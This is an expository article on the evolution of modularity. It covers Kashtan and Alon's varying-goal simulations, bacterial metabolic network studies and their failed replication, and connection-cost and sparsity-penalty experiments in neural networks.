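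Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, use bacterial nutrition as an example. A bacterium that needs the amino acid histidine has to make its own if its surroundings contain none. If they contain plenty, it can import histidine and make less. The same is true of many other nutrients, so a new environment often requires a new combination of familiar tasks. A bacterium with a separate pathway for each nutrient only has to turn some pathways up and others down.

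### Evolving circuits and small neural networks

Kashtan and Alon tested the theory on two kinds of simulated network. The first was a logic circuit made of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs "false" only when both are true, and enough of these gates together can compute any logical function. The circuits had four inputs, and the first goal was

(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z),

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The second goal had OR in place of AND. Both goals therefore need the same two XORs and differ only in how to combine them.

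Under the first goal alone, evolution typically produced a 10-gate circuit with no separable parts. When the goal switched every 20 generations, it typically produced an 11-gate circuit with three modules, as *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* illustrates. Two modules computed the XORs, and the third combined their results. Each time the goal switched, the circuits adapted by rewiring a few connections.

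The two goals disagree whenever exactly one of the XORs is true, which happens for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. A circuit that was perfect before the switch is therefore right only half the time after it, no better than guessing. Its descendants have 20 generations to adapt before the goal switches back, so a lineage that needs extensive rewiring will do badly under both goals.

The second experiment used the retina task, with four-layer networks and a goal that alternated between "left AND right" and "left OR right". The 600 networks evolved in separate groups, or islands, but every ten generations copies of each island's 50 best networks replaced eliminated networks on the others. Networks evolved under a fixed goal were again non-modular, while those evolved under the alternating goals developed the three-part design that a person would probably choose.

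In one control, Kashtan and Alon started with modular networks and held the goal fixed, and modularity quickly fell. In another, they changed the goals at random, without shared subgoals, and no modules appeared. They proposed that repeated switching between goals with shared subgoals leads a population to a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that the networks in this region seem to be the modular ones.

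This partly answers the objection that evolvability helps only later, because here the benefit is never more than 20 generations away. But the experimenters chose that interval, and in nature the argument works only if environments change often enough for selection to favor quick adaptation before the disadvantages of modularity, such as the extra gate, eliminate the modular lineages.

### Whether changing goals speed up evolution

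In simulations reported in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007), initially random populations often reached a goal in fewer generations when it alternated with related goals than when it stayed fixed. The speedup was greater for harder goals. For logic circuits, it grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a fixed goal. If one fixed goal takes ten times as long to reach as another, its speedup is about five times as large, so under varying goals it takes only about twice as long.

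Kashtan and colleagues suggested that a population under a fixed goal gets stuck on local peaks, solutions that every small change makes worse. When the goal switches, small changes to those solutions may become improvements and lead to better ones. Lorenz and colleagues note that randomly varying goals sometimes sped up evolution too. The speedup is therefore less specific to modularly varying goals than the evolution of modules is.

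Modularity can also evolve when goals differ between places rather than changing over time. In a later simulation that Lorenz and colleagues describe, networks became very good at their local goals, but they became modular only when extinctions kept emptying some of the places. Modular networks then had an advantage because they adapted quickly to a vacant niche. Recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different individuals, was very important for rapid adaptation in this simulation, though it hadn't been in the earlier ones. This fits Sun and Deem's finding that a changing environment produced modularity only when individuals exchanged genes.

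### A model simple enough to solve

A made-up system with only two weights shows how changing goals can remove a connection. Its output is *a* times its first input plus *b* times its second. Suppose the first goal is to output 1 when both inputs are 1, which requires

a + b = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of weights do this. If large weights carry a small cost in proportion to a² + b², the cheapest pair is (0.5, 0.5), because its squares add up to 0.5, while those of (1, 0) add up to 1. So a system with only this goal ends up using both inputs. Suppose the second goal is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, which requires

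a − b = 1.

For this goal alone, the solution with the smallest weights is (0.5, −0.5), which again uses both inputs. But the only pair that meets both goals is (1, 0), which doesn't use the second input.

Switching between the goals reaches this pair quickly. If the weights start at (0, 0), the shortest route to the line a + b = 1 ends at (0.5, 0.5). When the goal changes, the shortest route from there to the line a − b = 1 ends at (1, 0). That point is on both lines, so switching goals again changes the weights little.

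Kashtan, Mayo, Kalisky and Alon worked out the general case in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. Their system turns *N* inputs into *N* outputs by multiplying them by a table of weights A. Each goal is a short list of inputs and the outputs they should produce. If the inputs are the columns of a table V and the desired outputs are the columns of a table U, the fitness is

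F = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²,

where the last term measures the error, as in Friedlander and colleagues' model, and the term with ε is the cost of the weights. The model assumes that ε is small, so getting the right output matters much more than saving on weights. A modular table has all its non-zero entries in blocks along the diagonal, as Simon's table of heat flows nearly does, so each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

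The weights change in proportion to the slope of the fitness. This is gradient descent with a small penalty on the squared weights, so the results apply directly to gradient descent, at least for a system this simple. Genetic algorithms gave similar results on the same model.

In one example with three inputs and three outputs, the modular solution has a penalty of 5ε, while the lowest-penalty solution to the first goal alone is non-modular and has a penalty of 3.7ε. If that goal stays fixed, the system drifts to the non-modular solution. If the goal alternates with a second one that the modular solution also satisfies, the system rapidly becomes modular. Once the goals stop changing, it slowly becomes non-modular again.

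In the two-weight example, the system approaches the line of correct solutions at a rate of 4 + 2ε, then drifts along it towards the solution with the lowest penalty at a rate of only 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the drift is about 200 times slower than the approach. Under alternating goals this slow drift disappears, because a direction that makes no difference to one goal usually makes a large difference to the other.

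The model therefore shows a speedup of roughly 1/ε, but this differs somewhat from the speedup that Kashtan and colleagues found in circuits. With a fixed goal, the two-weight system gives almost the right output very early, then takes a long time to find the weights with the smallest penalty. In the circuits, reaching the right output was the slow part. The model also has no local peaks for a population to get stuck on.

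### What switching itself contributes

A system trained on a + b = 1 and a − b = 1 at the same time would also end up at (1, 0), the only pair that satisfies both equations. The same holds for the general model. If the goals alternate very quickly, the system in effect maximises its average fitness over all of them, much as gradient descent does over random batches of training data. The result depends on the goals together containing enough information to determine every weight. A single goal has too few examples for this, but two or more may have enough.

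For switching to produce modularity, the common solution also has to be modular. If the second goal in the two-weight example were a − b = 0.2, switching would lead just as quickly to (0.6, 0.4), which uses both inputs. In larger systems, two random goals usually have no common solution, and the weights fluctuate around a point that solves neither goal well, an outcome called "evolutionary confusion". When random goals do share a non-modular solution, the system rapidly becomes non-modular. So in this model, switching leads to a solution the goals share, and any modularity comes entirely from the goals.

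The circuits and the retina networks are different because their goals conflict whenever only one of the two subgoals is met. Without an extra input that identifies the current goal, no single network can satisfy both, so the network has to change at every switch. In these cases, switching can favor networks that are easy to change, while training on the average of the two goals can't.

One version of the solvable model comes closer to this situation. Its two goals have modular solutions a small distance η apart. The system becomes modular and then moves back and forth between the two solutions, adapting almost perfectly if each goal lasts long enough for it to cover that distance. If each goal lasts too long, the system drifts towards the best non-modular solution for that goal.

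The model gives exact conditions under which a system becomes modular, so it is about as close to a selection theorem as this theory has come. Another limitation is that its system is a single table of weights, which is completely determined by what it does to every possible input. Two systems with the same behaviour must therefore have the same weights, so the model can't address the hardest part of the problem, which is explaining why a modular network should be selected over a non-modular one with identical behaviour.

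Once there is a second layer, as in Friedlander and colleagues' model, modular and non-modular networks can tie. Suppose the goals require each of two outputs to copy its own input. Two layers whose weight matrices each have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) do this with separate pathways. Two layers whose matrices each have rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) do the same, apart from rounding, but connect every unit to every unit in the next layer. The squared weights add up to 4 in both networks, so a penalty on that sum doesn't favour either. Switching among goals that both networks already satisfy can't favour either, so something else would have to break the tie, such as the multiplicative mutations in that model.

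### Bacteria in stable and changing habitats

If changing goals maintain modules, species in stable environments should lose them. Parter and colleagues looked for this in the metabolic networks of 117 species of bacteria. Each node in these networks is a substance, and a connection means that a reaction converts one substance into another. The researchers sorted the species into six classes and ranked the classes from the least variable habitat to the most:

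1. bacteria that can live only with a host (35 species)
2. specialists in places such as hot vents on the sea floor (5)
3. bacteria that live in fresh water or seawater (4)
4. free-living bacteria that often associate with a host (42)
5. bacteria that live in several kinds of environment (28)
6. soil bacteria (3)

The networks were more modular in the more variable habitats, with a correlation of 0.63 between Qm and the ranking. In species from variable habitats, most modules also had one recognisable function, such as making amino acids, while in species from stable habitats they usually mixed several functions. The result is more interesting than a difference in Q alone because it concerns functional specialisation as well as wiring.

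Parter and colleagues used two related bacteria to illustrate how modules might be lost. *E. coli*, which moves between the gut and the outside world, makes a chemical called AICAR through two separate pathways, one of which also produces histidine. It keeps both because different environments require different pathways. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and constantly makes histidine for them, so it can get its AICAR from the histidine pathway, and the two pathways have partly merged.

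The correlation is less convincing than it first appears. Species in more variable habitats also had larger networks. The correlation fell to 0.24 when the researchers removed the effect of size statistically, but stayed at 0.59 when they reduced every network to 60 nodes, so the two corrections give different estimates of how much size matters. The classes are also very uneven in size. Soil bacteria, the top-ranked class, include only three species, and the result seems to depend largely on the contrast between the 35 host-bound species and the others. Finally, the ranking measures how much habitats vary, whereas the theory requires them to vary in a modular way.

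Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the species, using the same habitat classes. The rank correlation between modularity and habitat variability was 0.31 with an early database of metabolic reactions and −0.03 with the latest one. The networks from the latest database had an average of 59% more substances and 69% more connections.

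In bacteria from variable habitats, the reactions added in the update seem to have more often linked substances already in the network, which would blur its modules. In host-bound bacteria, they seem to have more often brought in new substances and pathways. Takemoto offers this only as a likely explanation, but if it is right, the original pattern came from gaps in what biochemists knew about the less-studied species.

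The update also weakened the evidence for the role of gene exchange. Species that had acquired more genes from other organisms had more modular networks in the old data, but the correlation fell from 0.41 to a statistically insignificant 0.15 in the new data. Takemoto did find that, among 383 species, those that use oxygen or live at extremely high temperatures had slightly less modular networks.

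Other comparisons do not support the habitat result. *Current Understanding of the Formation and Adaptation of Metabolic Systems*, a 2012 review, describes a study that found no relationship between habitat variability and modularity in archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but form a separate domain of life. Takemoto reports that Zhou and Nakhleh found no relationship in their data either. Zhou and Nakhleh's *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* adds that even if there were a real correlation, modularity could be the cause, since bacteria whose metabolic networks are already modular may be better at colonising varied habitats.

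Takemoto doesn't claim to have refuted the theory, and a better measure of habitat variability might still reveal an effect. The *Buchnera* example doesn't depend on Q or on a comparison of whole databases. Another suggestive case is that ribosomal proteins, which do much the same job in every cell, tend to be less modular than proteins specific to a few cell types. But other explanations could also fit these isolated observations, and for now the main support for modularly varying goals comes from simulations.

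### The failed replication

That makes it more worrying that, in 2022, the AI Safety Camp team mostly failed to replicate one of the main simulations. The team evolved small networks on the retina task, first with a fixed goal and then with a goal that alternated between AND and OR. The networks were not modular in either case, and trying different mutation rates, population sizes and ways of selecting parents did not produce modules.

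The replication was not exact, because the team left out the logic circuits, as the neural networks were easier to implement, and used a simpler selection rule than Kashtan and Alon. It argued that an effect as general as the theory claims should survive small changes. That is fair, but the change in selection rule may not be small. In Friedlander and colleagues' model, very strict selection kept modules from evolving by removing intermediate networks that performed slightly worse. Kashtan and Alon's islands might have preserved such networks for longer than a single population would. The team planned a closer replication to find out, and also planned to repeat the circuit experiment.

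The failure has at least two possible explanations. One is that the team's algorithm couldn't find modular networks at all, in which case the failure is weak evidence about whether changing goals favour them. The other is that the algorithm found non-modular networks that coped with the switch just as well. A more exact account of why a modular network should have an advantage helps explain how that could happen.

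### When a change of goal counts as modular

Kashtan and Alon's 2005 experiments used goals that a person could easily see were modular. The solvable model's definition is exact but applies only to linear systems. The AI Safety Camp team therefore proposed a definition that could apply to any network. Under this definition, a change of goal is modular if there are two networks, one for each goal, that both perform as well as possible and have identical weights except in a single module. The change from AND to OR is modular because only the final part of the network has to differ.

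A commenter pointed out that almost any change of goal counts as modular under this definition. Large networks often need only a small share of their weights, perhaps 10%, to do a task. Solutions to any two unrelated goals could therefore be put in the same 10% of the network. The other 90% does nothing, so it can be identical in both networks, and the change counts as modular. The team accepted the objection.

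Counting only the weights that affect the output would deal with that example, but the definition would still fail in other cases. A large network could store a complete solution to each goal and change only the few weights that choose between them. Nearly all the weights would again stay the same, even if the goals had nothing in common. A better definition would probably have to require that the unchanged part helps achieve both goals.

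The definition also requires only that suitable modular networks exist, not that training or evolution will find them. To support the second claim, the team argued that modularity makes the search smaller. When the goal changes, a typical non-modular network may need changes to nearly all its weights, while a modular one needs changes to only those in one module. If the module contains a tenth of the weights, the optimiser has a tenth as many dimensions to search.

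How much this helps depends on the optimiser. If each weight had two possible values, an optimiser that tried every combination would have about 10³⁰ to try in a network of 100 weights, but only 1,024 in a module of 10. Gradient descent is far more efficient. Near a solution, the number of steps it needs depends on how much steeper the loss is in its steepest direction than in its shallowest. The team guessed that this ratio grows somewhere between the square root of the number of weights and the number itself. A module with a tenth of the weights would then adapt roughly 3 to 10 times as fast. Farther from a solution, where gradient descent can get stuck, the team expected a larger advantage.

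### The problem with repeating the same switch

This argument compares a modular network with a typical non-modular one, but evolution can also produce atypical ones. Among the huge number of non-modular networks, a few may need even less change than a modular one for a particular switch between goals. If the same switch recurs often, selection has many chances to favor them. The team thought this might have happened in its replication.

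A non-modular network can switch between AND and OR especially easily, because both goals depend only on how many objects are present. Suppose a network with no separate left and right parts counts the objects as 0, 1 or 2, and its final unit outputs "true" if the count reaches a threshold. The network computes AND when the threshold is 2 and OR when it is 1, so it can switch goals by changing a single number, exactly as the modular network does. It would have trouble only with a goal such as "left but not right", which depends on which object is present.

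The team was somewhat encouraged by Clune and colleagues' finding that networks that had become modular under a connection cost adapted faster when the goal changed just once, from AND to OR. Those networks had no earlier chance to tune themselves to that switch. The team concluded that modular networks may be better at handling changes in general, although a non-modular network specialised for a particular change can handle that change better.

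There is some evidence that repeated switching need not lead to such narrow tuning. *Facilitated Variation*, a 2008 study of simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules, found that organisms which had evolved under modularly varying goals also adapted well to new goals, but only when these were related to the old ones. Their genomes contained positions where a single mutation greatly altered one module and hardly affected the others. A network that had only memorised one switch would be unlikely to adapt this way, so the circuits had apparently learned something about the subgoals.

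### Goals that never repeat

As a remedy, the team proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set, keeping the subgoals the same and never repeating a goal. They called this randomly sampled modularly varying goals. No network could then become tuned to a particular switch between goals, and the best preparation for the next goal would be to have each subgoal's answer available separately. The team also recognised that the optimiser might fail to keep up with the changes.

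The usual retina task has too few goals for this. There are only 16 ways to assign "true" or "false" to the four combinations of left and right objects, and six of these ignore at least one side. The other 10 combine both subgoals, but they would soon start to repeat. Three subgoals give 256 possible goals and four give 65,536, so a proper test needs at least a few more subgoals. The team accepted occasional repeats, as long as they were too rare for networks to adapt to particular switches.

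For gradient descent, the team suggested giving an image-recognition network pictures of two handwritten digits and asking it to add them, subtract them or combine them in some other way. The arithmetic would change, but recognising each digit would remain a subgoal. The team had not run this experiment when it made the suggestion, and there seems to be no published test of gradient descent with goals that never repeat. A convincing test would need a comparison network that learned all the operations at once, with an extra input indicating which one to use. If that network became just as modular, the modularity would come from having several tasks, and switching between them would be unnecessary.

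## The cost of connections

Changing goals can favour modules only if the environment changes in the right way and often enough. A cost on connections could favour them even in a constant environment. If every connection between an organism's parts uses resources, selection will tend to remove connections that contribute little, and the remaining ones may fall into clusters. Modularity would then be a by-product of selection for fewer connections. This avoids the objection that evolvability brings benefits only later, because saving resources helps the organism in every generation.

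### Wiring in brains and in cells

The theory is most plausible for brains, where the connections are physical fibres. Clune and colleagues point out that an animal has to build each connection, maintain it and spend energy sending signals along it, and that longer connections delay signals more. They cite several studies suggesting that nervous systems keep the total length of their wiring close to the minimum, either by having few long connections or by placing neurons near the ones they communicate with. They trace the idea that modules could be a side effect of saving wiring to an 1899 work by Santiago Ramón y Cajal, one of the founders of neuroscience.

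The strength of selection for short wiring cannot be inferred from the fact that wiring is short. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, call its strength an open question. They also mention computer chips, whose designers try to minimise wiring and end up with a hierarchy of modules. However, chip designers have other reasons to work in modules.

The evidence is much thinner for gene and metabolic networks, where a connection is an interaction between molecules rather than a wire. Clune and colleagues suggest some costs that such interactions might have:

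- Another step in a signalling pathway could delay an urgent response.
- A gene has room for only so many binding sites nearby, and each extra site is more DNA to copy.
- A protein that already binds many partners has little free surface left for another.

These are reasonable guesses, but Clune and colleagues present them as hypotheses for future work. The theory could therefore be right about brains but explain little about the bacterial networks biologists have used to test the effects of changing goals.

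Jacobs and Jordan did an early test of the idea on artificial neural networks in 1992. According to Clune and colleagues, those networks, which learned rather than evolved, became more modular when they were trained to keep their connections short as well as perform well. A later study failed to reproduce the result with other learning algorithms, which raised doubts about how general it was.

### Evolving networks that pay for their connections

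Clune and colleagues ran the first evolutionary test. They evolved networks on the retina task with the fixed goal "left AND right". They selected for performance alone in 50 runs and for both performance and low connection cost in another 50. Each run lasted 25,000 generations.

The cost of a network was the sum of the squared lengths of its connections, so a connection of length 4 added as much as sixteen of length 1. A connection's strength did not affect its cost. Before measuring the lengths, the researchers moved the internal units to the positions that minimised the total, because real nervous systems also seem to place their neurons in ways that keep connections short.

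To choose a parent, the algorithm drew two networks at random. In 75% of cases, it compared only their performance. In the other 25%, it also compared their connection costs, and one network won only if it was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A lower connection cost therefore could not by itself outweigh worse performance. If neither network won, the algorithm picked the one with fewer similar competitors. The results were much the same when every comparison included connection cost.

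The table gives the main results. The last two rows come from a further experiment in which the goal changed once. All figures are medians except the percentages of runs.

| Measure | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of the 256 patterns classified correctly | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Runs with the left and right pixels in different modules | 0% | 56% |
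| Runs with units that perfectly answer the left and right subproblems | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

The rise in Q is hard to interpret on its own because networks that evolved with the connection cost had fewer connections, which can itself raise Q. Clune and colleagues also found that, among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs tended to have a higher Q, whatever their performance. Q rose even on the non-modular four-pixel problem. So part of the increase probably comes from sparseness rather than from the task.

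The two tests of function are better evidence, because a network could be sparse without keeping the left pixels separate from the right ones, and could keep them separate without containing a unit that detects left objects. No run without the connection cost passed either test, but 56% of runs with it kept the pixels separate and 39% contained such a unit. Many runs with the cost still failed, so a selection theorem based on connection costs could at best show that modules are likely on this problem.

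The networks performed better with the connection cost, even though it was an additional demand on them. The median network got about five of the 256 patterns wrong without the cost and none wrong with it. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is because smaller networks have fewer weights to optimise and a mutation in a modular network does less damage elsewhere. The result is compatible with the earlier observation that the best possible non-modular designs usually beat the best possible modular ones, because evolution may never find the best non-modular design.

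### A map of the possible networks

Clune and colleagues' map of the best networks at each combination of cost and modularity helps explain why the cost had this effect. They made the map by combining the results of 30 searches. Each search aimed both to find networks that performed well and to find networks whose cost and modularity differed from those of the networks it had already found. Random sampling could not produce the map, because more than two billion randomly generated networks all performed badly.

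The search found perfect networks across the map, so selection for performance alone does not favour the modular ones. But among perfect networks with a cost below about 125, lower-cost networks tended to be more modular, and the lowest-cost ones were highly modular. Selection against cost therefore pushed populations towards the modular part of the map. Many populations without this pressure stayed among high-cost, non-modular networks, including in areas where the search found no perfect ones.

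The map comes close to what a selection theorem would need because it identifies a cost that separates modular networks from non-modular ones that perform equally well. However, the researchers observed this relationship between cost and modularity on one small problem and did not derive it from properties of the task. They found a similar relationship on problems made of several XOR functions.

### Ruling out other explanations

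The default cost could have separated left from right just because the left pixels are close together, since penalizing length tends to connect nearby pixels to the same units. Clune and colleagues ran two tests, which showed that the effect doesn't depend on the pixels' layout. When they shuffled the positions of the inputs at the start of each run, the cost still raised Q, to 0.35, and improved performance. They also penalized the number of connections instead of their length, which removes geometry from the cost entirely, and again found higher modularity and performance.

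Another possibility was that any second objective would have helped by making the population more varied. When the researchers gave each network a random number and selected for high numbers, the networks were less modular and performed worse than those with a connection cost.

They also tried making mutations more likely to remove connections than to add them. Even when removals were ten times as likely, the networks did not end up with fewer connections or become modular, presumably because selection for performance kept replacing the connections that mutation removed. By contrast, the multiplicative mutations of Friedlander and colleagues produced modules without any connection cost.

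The simulations also covered two problems made of XOR functions, one with five separate XORs and one that combined XORs in a hierarchy. Networks with a connection cost formed separate modules for the subproblems in nearly every run, and networks without it almost never did. These problems divide more cleanly than the retina task, which may explain the higher success rate. Another research group, which had read an early version of the paper, reported that a connection cost also produced modularity in optimised computer chip layouts.

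### Faster adaptation as a side effect

The adaptation experiment began with networks that had reached perfect performance. To get 50 of these for the AND goal, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs with the connection cost and 320 without it. They then made 1,000 copies of each network, switched the goal to OR and let evolution continue until a perfect network appeared or 5,000 generations had passed. They repeated this 50 times per network and also ran the experiment from OR to AND.

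Networks that had evolved with the connection cost adapted roughly twenty times faster in both directions. Modularity is one likely reason, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. These networks may also have adapted faster because the cost still applied after the switch and because they were smaller, so they had fewer connections to change.

If modules do speed up adaptation, a connection cost could solve a problem for theories based on evolvability. Selection for evolvability can't favour modules until there is enough modularity to affect the speed of adaptation. Clune and colleagues propose that connection costs could produce the first modules, which selection for evolvability could then strengthen.

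The simulations give some support to combining the two explanations, connection costs and changing goals. With a fixed goal, the connection cost produced about as much modularity as alternating goals did at their most effective, and the two together produced more than either alone. When goals alternated too slowly to have a strong effect, networks with the cost were clearly more modular than networks without it. The connection cost is therefore the less demanding explanation, because it does not require the environment to change at a suitable rate.

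Later researchers have used connection costs as an engineering tool. Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, describe studies in which the costs helped evolving networks learn several skills without losing the earlier ones. Others have selected directly for a high Q. That may be useful in engineering, but it doesn't explain why organisms are modular, because there is no reason natural selection would favor a network for its Q.

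Ellefsen and colleagues also tried selecting for networks with a particular division into modules. This worked well on the retina task, where the right division is obvious. On a robot-walking task, where it isn't, selecting for a variety of divisions worked better. A connection cost has the advantage that nobody has to know the right division beforehand.

### From modules to hierarchy

Many biological networks are hierarchical, with modules that contain smaller modules. Mengistu and colleagues asked whether connection costs could explain this too. They evolved networks with eight inputs on a problem with a clear hierarchy. One solution applies AND to each of the four neighbouring pairs of inputs, then XOR to each pair of results, and then AND to the last two values. For example, the inputs 00, 11, 01 and 11 give 0, 1, 0 and 1 after the first step, 1 and 1 after the second, and 1 after the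 third. Selection depended only on the final answer, so networks could reach it in other ways.

Networks with and without a connection cost ended up performing about equally well, although those with the cost got there sooner. Networks without the cost tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer, while those with the cost solved the subproblems and then combined the answers. The networks with the cost were also more hierarchical and more modular, and they adapted faster when the problem changed to a related one.

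Hierarchy and modularity had a correlation of 0.92, so it was unclear which of them mattered. To separate them, Mengistu and colleagues ran another version of the experiment that selected for low modularity as well as good performance and low connection cost. The resulting networks were no more modular than those evolved without a connection cost, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the subproblems and adapted faster.

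This result suggests that penalizing connections can make a network divide up its work even when its modularity score stays low, so the score alone would miss the division of labour. The faster adaptation in Clune and colleagues' experiments may therefore have come partly from hierarchy, which they did not measure.

### Why the form of the penalty matters

Gradient descent can't delete a connection the way a mutation can, so researchers usually impose a connection cost by adding a regulariser, a term in the training objective that grows with the size of the weights. Two common choices are the sum of the squared weights and the sum of their absolute values, which have quite different effects on wiring.

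In the earlier two-layer example, squared weights could not break the tie between separate and mixed pathways. A single layer that passes on two signals is enough to show why. It can send each signal along its own connection, with weights

(1, 0) and (0, 1).

The layer could instead rotate the signals by 45 degrees, so that each output mixes both of them:

(0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71).

Suppose two units each copy a different input with a weight of 1. Rotating their outputs by 45 degrees mixes the inputs, so each unit now connects to both, and all four weights have an absolute value of about 0.71. The rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it if there is no nonlinearity in between. The squared weights add up to 2 in both versions, but the absolute weights add up to 2 in the unmixed version and about 2.83 in the mixed one. Of the two penalties, only the one on absolute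 values favors the unmixed wiring.

The same holds for other angles. After a rotation by an angle θ, the two penalties are

sum of squares = 2(cos²θ + sin²θ) = 2

sum of absolute values = 2(|cos θ| + |sin θ|).

Rotating the signals between layers mixes them without changing the sum of squared weights, whereas the sum of absolute weights is lowest when the signals stay separate. Most real networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, which prevents the next layer from simply undoing the rotation, so the mixed and separate versions are exactly equivalent under the sum of squares only in linear networks.

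The penalties also treat weak connections differently. Suppose the error from a weight *w* is ½(w − b)², where *b* is the value that would be best without any penalty. Adding a penalty of either 0.1|w| or 0.1w² changes the best value as follows:

| Best value without a penalty | With 0.1 times the absolute value | With 0.1 times the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

An absolute penalty removes a weak connection completely and slightly reduces a strong one. A squared penalty shrinks both by the same proportion and removes neither, because its slope approaches zero as the weight does. A network trained with a squared penalty can therefore keep many weak connections between its parts while adding almost nothing to the penalty.

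Clune and colleagues based their connection cost on the squared length of each connection, not its weight. Deleting even a weak connection eliminated its full cost, so their cost led to networks with fewer connections. Weight decay, the ordinary penalty on squared weights in neural-network training, is therefore a poor approximation of it.

Even a penalty that removes connections may not produce modules. It favours networks with few connections, and such a network could still be a single ring. Whether clusters form depends on the task and on what else the penalty favours.

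### Adding distance to trained networks

In a brain, distance matters as well as number. Ordinary neural networks have no equivalent, since their units have no positions. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes neither the output nor the usual penalties. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suspected that this is one reason artificial networks are less modular than brains. They gave every unit a position on a plane and trained the network to minimise

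prediction error + λ × Σ (length of connection × |weight|),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If every connection had the same length, this would be the ordinary penalty on absolute weights.

Gradient descent has trouble with this objective because it can't move a unit to a better position. A useful unit on the wrong side of the network may keep its long connections, since weakening them would increase the error before shorter ones could replace them. Liu and colleagues therefore paused training every few hundred steps and swapped pairs of units wherever that shortened the wiring. They called the whole method brain-inspired modular training.

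In one test, a network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs. It split into two parallel parts, one for each formula, so both its connectivity and its function became modular. In a similar comparison, the absolute penalty without distances or swaps produced a fairly sparse network that was not modular. The evidence is mostly visual, and the networks are small enough to inspect in a drawing.

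Separately wired modules did not always do different jobs. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 59, which works like addition on a clock with 59 hours, it formed three parallel modules. Disabling any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The researchers think the modules all computed the same sum and combined their answers, as in a vote.

The effect on performance depended on the task. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and accuracy on three other classification tasks stayed at 100%. Of three sets of formulas, the error rose by about 28% on one and to roughly eight and eleven times its original size on the other two. Liu and colleagues call the drop modest, which is fair in absolute terms because the errors were still very small.

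In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself over time. The network had 400 hidden units on a square grid and learned 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. About 100 units remained important after training. Units with similar roles sat near each other far more often than they did when their positions were shuffled. Under the ordinary absolute penalty, they were no more clustered than in a random arrangement.

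That comparison shows that functional groups can also become spatial groups, which would matter to someone interested in the layout of brains. It doesn't show that the ordinary penalty produces no groups. Without a penalty on distance, a unit's place on the grid is arbitrary, so a network could have good modules whose units are scattered all over it. The spatial arrangement seems to have done little harm to performance. For a given degree of sparseness, the networks with the distance penalty performed better than those with the ordinary penalty on the main set of tasks, and about equally well on a harder set of 84.

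### Sparse networks with several tasks

A more recent study, *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026), tests the form of the penalty directly. Its networks had three hidden layers of 300 units and were trained on five calculations at once. Given two seven-digit binary numbers *a* and *b*, a network had to produce the last seven binary digits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The penalty depended on the average of |w|^γ over each layer's weights, with no distances or swaps. Setting γ to 1 gives the absolute penalty, and setting it to 2 gives the squared one.

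Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the answer to each calculation changed. They then disabled all but the weights that mattered most for one calculation. The reduced network could still do that calculation fairly well, but it was worse at the rest.

They also computed a specialisation score, M. If *p* is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to a given calculation, the score for that weight is

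(Σp² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5),

where the sum runs over the five calculations. A weight that matters for only one calculation scores 1, and a weight that matters equally for all five scores 0. A weight that matters equally for two scores 0.375. M is the average over the selected weights, with more important weights counting for more.

Shi and colleagues compared four strengths of the absolute penalty, labelled 0, 1, 5 and 10, with 30 networks at each. Without a penalty, M after training was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three hidden layers. At strength 1, it was 0.44 in the second layer and 0.48 in the third. In the third layer, it reached 0.88 at strength 5 and did not rise further at strength 10. The first layer stayed weakly specialised at every strength.

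This pattern makes sense if the early layers compute things that several calculations need. Both *ab* and *a*(*a* + *b*) depend on *a*, for instance, so processing *a* separately for each would be wasteful. The later layers are closer to the outputs, where each calculation has its own units. The penalty therefore seems to separate the work specific to each task while leaving much of the shared work together.

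As the rotation example suggests, the results depended on the exponent. At strength 5, exponents of 0.5 and 1 gave compact sets of weights for each calculation and strong specialisation in the later layers. With an exponent of 2, the sets were much larger, kept less of their accuracy and were less specialised in those layers. Keeping the weights small is therefore not enough to produce this structure, at least on these tasks.

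Shi and colleagues offer a partial mathematical explanation. For a linear model with several tasks, they prove that the absolute penalty selects exactly the right features for each task, provided the useful features have a strong enough effect and the useless ones don't resemble them too closely. With exponents below 1, they prove only that a solution with the right features is a local minimum, which training may not reach.

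This has the form of a selection theorem, since it derives internal structure from a training objective. However, applying it to a real network requires assuming that the network behaves almost linearly around its trained weights. Shi and colleagues say they have not proved anything general about how nonlinear networks train.

They also checked whether the parts could work in a new arrangement. They fed the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights to compute a(a + b). With a = 3 and b = 4, for example, the addition part should give 7 and the multiplication part should give 21. This worked without retraining, and at penalty strengths 5 and 10 it was at least as accurate as the original network. It also worked to some extent without a penalty, but the parts were then much larger.

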